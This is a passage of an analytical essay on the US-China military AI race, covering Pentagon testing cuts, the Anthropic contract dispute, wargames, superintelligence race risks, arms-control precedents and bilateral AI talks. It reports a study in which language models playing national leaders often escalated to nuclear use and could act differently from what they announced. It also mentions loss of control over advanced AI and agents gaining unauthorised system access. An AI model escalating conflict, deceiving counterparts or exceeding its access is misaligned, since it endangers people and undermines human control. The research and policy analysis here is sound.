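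Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how a model behaves in military work. He also asked for figures on speed, usage and effects on missions, but none on errors or accidents. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units repeats the passage on alignment.

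Seven months before he signed the AI strategy, Hegseth began shrinking the Pentagon's independent testing office, which checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. His May 2025 memo cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number recovered to 45 by that September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had not filled all of those posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people there before the cut, including 82 civilians, and the memo allowed for 46 in all. The office was therefore due to lose about three-quarters of its civilian posts but only about half of its people.

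The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancelled programmes. But by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new weapons. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the remaining staff had more programmes than before, often in fields they did not know. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The auditors did not identify a case where this had happened.

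In 2026 the office also took its reports off the public internet, including some that had been available for years, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The fear is reasonable, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that the tests are getting worse.

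Rivalry with China does not obviously explain the cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth justified them as a way to save an expected $300 million a year and deliver weapons faster. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that forces without a new weapon also run risks, which is true if a war comes soon. If it comes in ten years, the Pentagon will have accepted untested weapons unnecessarily.

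The Pentagon has also neglected its office for responsible AI. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* relays an October 2026 audit that found the office had filled three of its ten posts and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That lapse began under President Biden, so Hegseth's preference for speed can't be the whole explanation.

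### The dispute with Anthropic

American staff used Anthropic's model Claude to help process targets in the war with Iran. In its Pentagon contract, Anthropic had barred the department from using the model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" and the company refused to drop these limits, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies, and a legal battle followed. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

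On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that orders national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. It also bars suppliers from disabling or significantly changing a system in service without the government's approval. The Pentagon has a serious argument, since no commander wants a weapon that a company can switch off during a war, but that doesn't justify removing a limit that both sides had accepted in advance.

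Competition between American companies mattered more in this dispute than competition with China. Because several firms sell similar models, the Pentagon could punish the one that insisted on limits and buy from the others. The memorandum makes this easier in future by requiring agencies to sign up several rival suppliers quickly. This resembles the model's result that more teams mean less safety, although here the customer asked for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's refusal may have slowed the Pentagon a little, but other software can still control autonomous weapons.

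### What PLA writers fear

Outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA has lowered its testing standards, but Chinese military writers discuss the dangers. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts who doubted that the PLA's AI systems were trustworthy enough for war.

A July 2025 article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident in battle, which would bring legal charges and moral condemnation. It called for research on the law and ethics of such machines.

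Articles like these show that PLA officers are allowed to voice such worries in public, which they probably couldn't do if party leaders considered the subject closed. The articles are weaker evidence of what the PLA will buy, since researchers linked to it are also working on swarms that need very little human oversight. Chinese diplomats also have an interest in appearing cautious while the Pentagon talks of speed.

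### Simulated crises

In a RAND wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study led by Yuna Huh Wong, players managed a future confrontation between China and the United States and its allies in East Asia. Players sometimes gave their forces more autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines then led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognising when an opponent wants to calm a crisis.

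A single game cannot show how likely such an accident is, and its designers had to guess how future weapons would behave. The finding about resolve is still useful because it suggests a reason to give up human control that is unrelated to the quality of the weapons. A government may switch its drones to autonomous mode to show resolve, just as it may put its forces on alert.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three commercial language models play the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states, two at a time, in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give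 way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

These results do not mean that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war 95 per cent of the time. The models faced no real consequences, they may have recognised the exercise as fiction, and Payne did not run the same games with people. Neither country has announced plans to let a language model command its forces, and both say people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a race in military AI, because faster weapons would leave leaders and their advisers less time to decide.

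### Three risks of a race to superintelligence

In October 2026 Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung applied the argument about haste to AI far more capable than people, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a state that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. The last danger is new, and racing increases it because developers have less time to work on alignment, spend less on safety research and keep more of their work secret, and because rival governments find it harder to cooperate.

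Rendall and his co-authors add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers separately judge whether a system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should race because a comfortable lead would let it slow down when necessary and work on safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a bigger lead means more caution. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far ahead, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead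 to improve safety.

A lead in AI may not last long enough to be useful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He argues, mainly about civilian regulation, that a country that drops its safeguards to move faster gives up permanent protection for a temporary advantage.

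A race could also reduce human control over nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. Rendall and his co-authors think automation could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, so a shift in power could lead directly to less human control.

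### Why a military might keep control anyway

An unreliable weapon endangers the army that owns it, a risk missing from the racing model, in which safety only slows a team down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and a US Navy jet for enemy missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. In 2023 Hicks, who launched Replicator, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Joint Base San Antonio.

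Suppose that in the model, reliability also makes a system more useful, so that safety adds bs to a team's score as well as subtracting s. The score becomes c − (1 − b)s. If b is 0.5, precautions slow a team half as much, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. If b is more than 1, a team that cuts safety lowers its own score. Drones probably have a higher b than the first superintelligence would, because armies use them repeatedly and can learn from their failures.

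Trump's June 2026 memorandum contains some of this reasoning. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust beyond expected conditions, steerable to a commander's intent and controllable if it drifts. It also holds commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons under Biden, sees more continuity than change in it, though he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Reliability also has to be tested, and the Pentagon cut the independent office that oversees the tests.

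The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the military, which gives Chinese leaders a similar reason to want weapons they can control. Even in the Cold War, neither superpower wanted the other's weapons to go off without orders. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

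But a military can want obedient weapons without wanting a person to approve every attack. Approval takes time and needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, so a commander may decide that a drone is most dependable when it finishes its mission alone. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken requirements for human approval than standards of reliability, and the Joint Staff's 2026 targeting guidance already suggests this.

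## Can such a race be limited?

Governments can try to slow an arms race with arms control, meaning agreements that limit which weapons each side has or how it uses them. Between 1922 and 1995 they agreed to limit battleships, nuclear missiles, germ weapons and blinding lasers. Some agreements lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons agreement on a huge scale almost as soon as it had signed.

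### Four earlier limits

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. No new battleship or battlecruiser could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a foreign shipyard, but a battleship took about three years to build, in yards that naval attachés could watch, and each government had to report the size of its new ships. Attachés could not weigh a hull, and Italy and Japan built cruisers a tenth to a fifth heavier than the treaty allowed, too little to change the balance between the fleets.

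The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, though the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the three Pacific powers also promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left the Japanese navy the strongest in its own waters. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio. The treaty ended because Japan wanted a bigger navy. In December 1934, three years after its army seized Manchuria, Japan openly gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens that hid the hull.

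In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each site. The negotiators counted silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could photograph them, and each side promised not to hide them or interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and tore the radar down.

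The ABM Treaty lasted for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Complying had been fairly easy, since missile defences were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. The freeze on launchers achieved less because it did not count warheads, and both sides went on fitting several to each missile. Under a second SALT treaty, in 1979, if either side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to it until 1986.

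The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on what its owners intend. The convention sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

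Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from a defector in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. The programme had stayed largely secret for more than fifteen years, longer than the seven years of secrecy that made cheating worthwhile in the earlier example of two countries deciding each year whether to build a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

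The ban on blinding lasers had no inspectors either, but it has held. In October 1995 governments agreed not to use or sell laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled development of such a laser that month, and a Chinese company had shown one at an arms fair that year. No army has openly used such a weapon in battle since. Governments gave up little, because no army depended on these weapons yet and armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle sensors. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, because it would have left many soldiers with burnt retinas.

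Governments therefore don't always need inspectors to limit a weapon that their commanders can do without. When commanders do want the weapon, as they wanted battleships and missiles, the limit has to apply to something each side can see and count. Even then, it lasts only while both governments prefer it to the alternative.

### Checking a drone's software

Autonomous weapons are more like germ weapons than battleships, because the same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on how its owner uses it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that an attack drone may switch between strikes a person approves and strikes its software carries out alone, depending on the mission.

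Existing definitions of autonomous weapons don't help much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that narrow ones like China's leave out most weapons now in use or close to it, while critics of the American definition complain that it includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer oversight of any military system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves the attack. That would cover targeting software like Maven as well as drones. A government could apply this rule to its own forces, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty because a foreign observer can't see whether a drone uses machine learning.

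Inspections could detect a banned part but would help little against banned software. If one drone in twenty contained the part, inspectors who opened 60 drones at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With banned software, the owner could load an approved version on every drone the night before an inspection and restore the banned one afterwards. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but a government that showed a rival how its drones recognise a ship would also reveal how to disguise one.

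The SALT rule about types offers a partial solution. Two governments could agree to count every drone as autonomous if its type can attack by itself. This might work for large drones, since satellites can count jets like Fury and the GJ-11 on runways, but they cannot count small drones, thousands of which fit in a warehouse. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a good processor could also qualify, so a limit on autonomous drones would become a limit on armed drones in general.

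In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. Each army would keep a sealed electronic record of the human command behind every strike, and would hand over the relevant record if another state questioned one. This could expose some cheating after an incident if the accused government cooperated. The records would be least useful when an enemy has cut the radio link, which is when commanders have the strongest reason to let a drone act alone. Wreckage can provide more evidence, but only after fighting has started. Ukrainian engineers, for example, have found Nvidia processors in Russian drones that seem able to recognise targets.

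### The UN talks and the military AI summits

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules before the treaty's review conference opened in Geneva in November 2026, but not on whether the rules should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

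UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Diplomats said Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, after a last night of argument over a few words, the conference told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. The agreement still goes further than the previous twelve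 years of talks, when diplomats had no mandate to produce an instrument.

Khaama Press does not list China among the opponents. China's own proposed ban covers so few weapons that China could support some binding rules without changing its plans.

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus forum, as Canada did with landmines after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban in 1996. More than 120 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States or China. It might make some American allies less willing to buy or host such weapons, which would put more pressure on the United States than on China.

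A separate series of summits, on "responsible AI in the military domain", has produced only voluntary texts. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about the same number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the summit's text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Since 2023 the United States has also promoted its own declaration, which more than 50 states have joined, but not China.

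### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have had more success in talking, though they have agreed to very little. Their first official talks on the dangers of AI took place in Geneva in 2024. According to attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap".

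In November 2024 Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed in Peru that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could keep that promise and still let software sort radar warnings or suggest targets, so the Los Angeles Times overstates it by calling it an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither leader proposed a way to verify compliance or gave up anything his country was known to want. Two months earlier China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar sentence about nuclear weapons, so it may object to the forum more than the principle.

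The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing these talks. Its interest grew in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. After the Washington summit in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government writes "AI". The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it.

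Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A drone that fired on a ship by mistake would also call for a quick explanation, but the armed forces would have to give it.

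The armed forces are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication. In September they promised to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but by mid-November they had not finished it. Kommersant's *SCMP*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that China had proposed the memorandum and was keen on it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Existing arrangements deal with collisions at sea or in the air and would be of little use in a crisis over Taiwan.

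Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after the meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" that day but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

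Neither government put the military understanding in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account names no limits on weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. If approving the operation is enough, the rule changes almost nothing, because an officer could send a swarm to sink an invasion fleet and let the drones choose every ship. The rule would not cover any attack that was not "major".

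### What each option would cost

A stricter agreement would require each government to show more of its forces to the other.

| Option | What each side would reveal | What each side would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Software, radio links, records of attacks | Drones that fight on when jammed; perhaps ships' defensive guns |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Which targets its software recognises | Anti-personnel swarms, but not attacks on ships or radars |
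| No armed drones in agreed areas | Roughly where its drones patrol | Armed patrols near Taiwan or the Chinese coast |
| Rules for encounters with uncrewed craft | Which craft are uncrewed, perhaps which are autonomous | Some freedom to harass the other side |
| Hotline for incidents | Its own accidents | Almost nothing |
| Exchange of testing methods | How it tests, and what faults it looks for | A small advantage, if the rival's weapons become more reliable |

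A full ban is the hardest to imagine, because it would be the hardest to verify and each side would lose the most if the other cheated. Both would give up less by banning only autonomous attacks on people, which the Red Cross has asked for along with a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. The most important targets in a war over Taiwan would be ships, aircraft and radars, and a ban on attacking people would still let both militaries attack these. PLA-linked researchers would have to stop their work on swarms for killing people in cities. But cheating would be harder to prove than with blinding lasers, because a drone causes the same wounds whether or not a pilot is steering it.

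A limit on where armed drones may operate has a precedent in the 1922 promise not to fortify Pacific islands, and radar can show whether a drone has crossed a line. The limit would have to apply to all armed drones, since radar can't show whether a person is in control. The Taiwan Strait is the obvious place for such a line, but it is also where agreement would be hardest, because the Chinese government would object to any rule implying that Taiwan is not its own territory, and the US Navy insists on its right to sail and fly there.

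Rules for encounters look more promising. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks on each other. The agreement needed no inspectors because captains could see whether the other ship complied, and navy officers met every year to go over complaints. In 2014 the United States and China adopted similar rules, written for crewed ships and aircraft. Two years later, off the Philippines, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the American ship that had launched it, and returned it after five days. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states write such rules for autonomous craft, for example a requirement to mark them so that a captain knows nobody aboard will answer the radio. Rules like these would make an accidental clash less likely but would not reduce the number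 of drones either side builds.

A hotline requires even less, but it works only if someone answers. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a request to speak with the American defence secretary. The two governments agreed to restore contacts in November 2023, but officials have used the line little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for building a habit of talking before an emergency, which seems sensible given that record.

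Exchanging test methods could make both sides' weapons safer without exposing the weapons themselves. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But in the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with such locks, for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. The exchange Bessent described concerns commercial AI models, and the two militaries would probably guard their drone tests more closely.

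### The sceptics' case

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only when it isn't needed. Friendly states agree on limits easily because they are unlikely to fight, while enemies who might fight won't accept limits that matter. The Washington treaty fits his argument, since it lasted only while Japan's leaders wanted good relations with the other naval powers. On this view, the promise about nuclear weapons and the understanding at Shenzhen were possible because they required no change from either side.

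SALT fits Gray's argument less well. President Richard Nixon signed the agreements in Moscow eighteen days after he ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, where Soviet cargo ships were docked. The two governments were on opposite sides of a war and still agreed to limits. Gray could answer that they limited only what they could do without, since both kept adding warheads.

Other objections are specific to this rivalry. In July 2024 China broke off talks on nuclear arms control to protest against American weapons sales to Taiwan, and the same dispute could end any agreement on drones. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist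 regulation" of AI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026) reports that on 30 November, two weeks before he was due to meet Xi again in Miami, his government warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier.

Russia and the other countries that make autonomous weapons would also make a limit harder to reach. If the United States and China agreed to hold back, American planners would still have to think about Russian drones, and Chinese planners about Indian ones. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, they had nearly all the world's supply and could ignore everyone else's. No two countries have a comparable share of the world's drones or of the software that guides them.

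Some sceptics expect governments to accept real limits only after a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants researchers to work out beforehand how such an error could start or prolong a war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.
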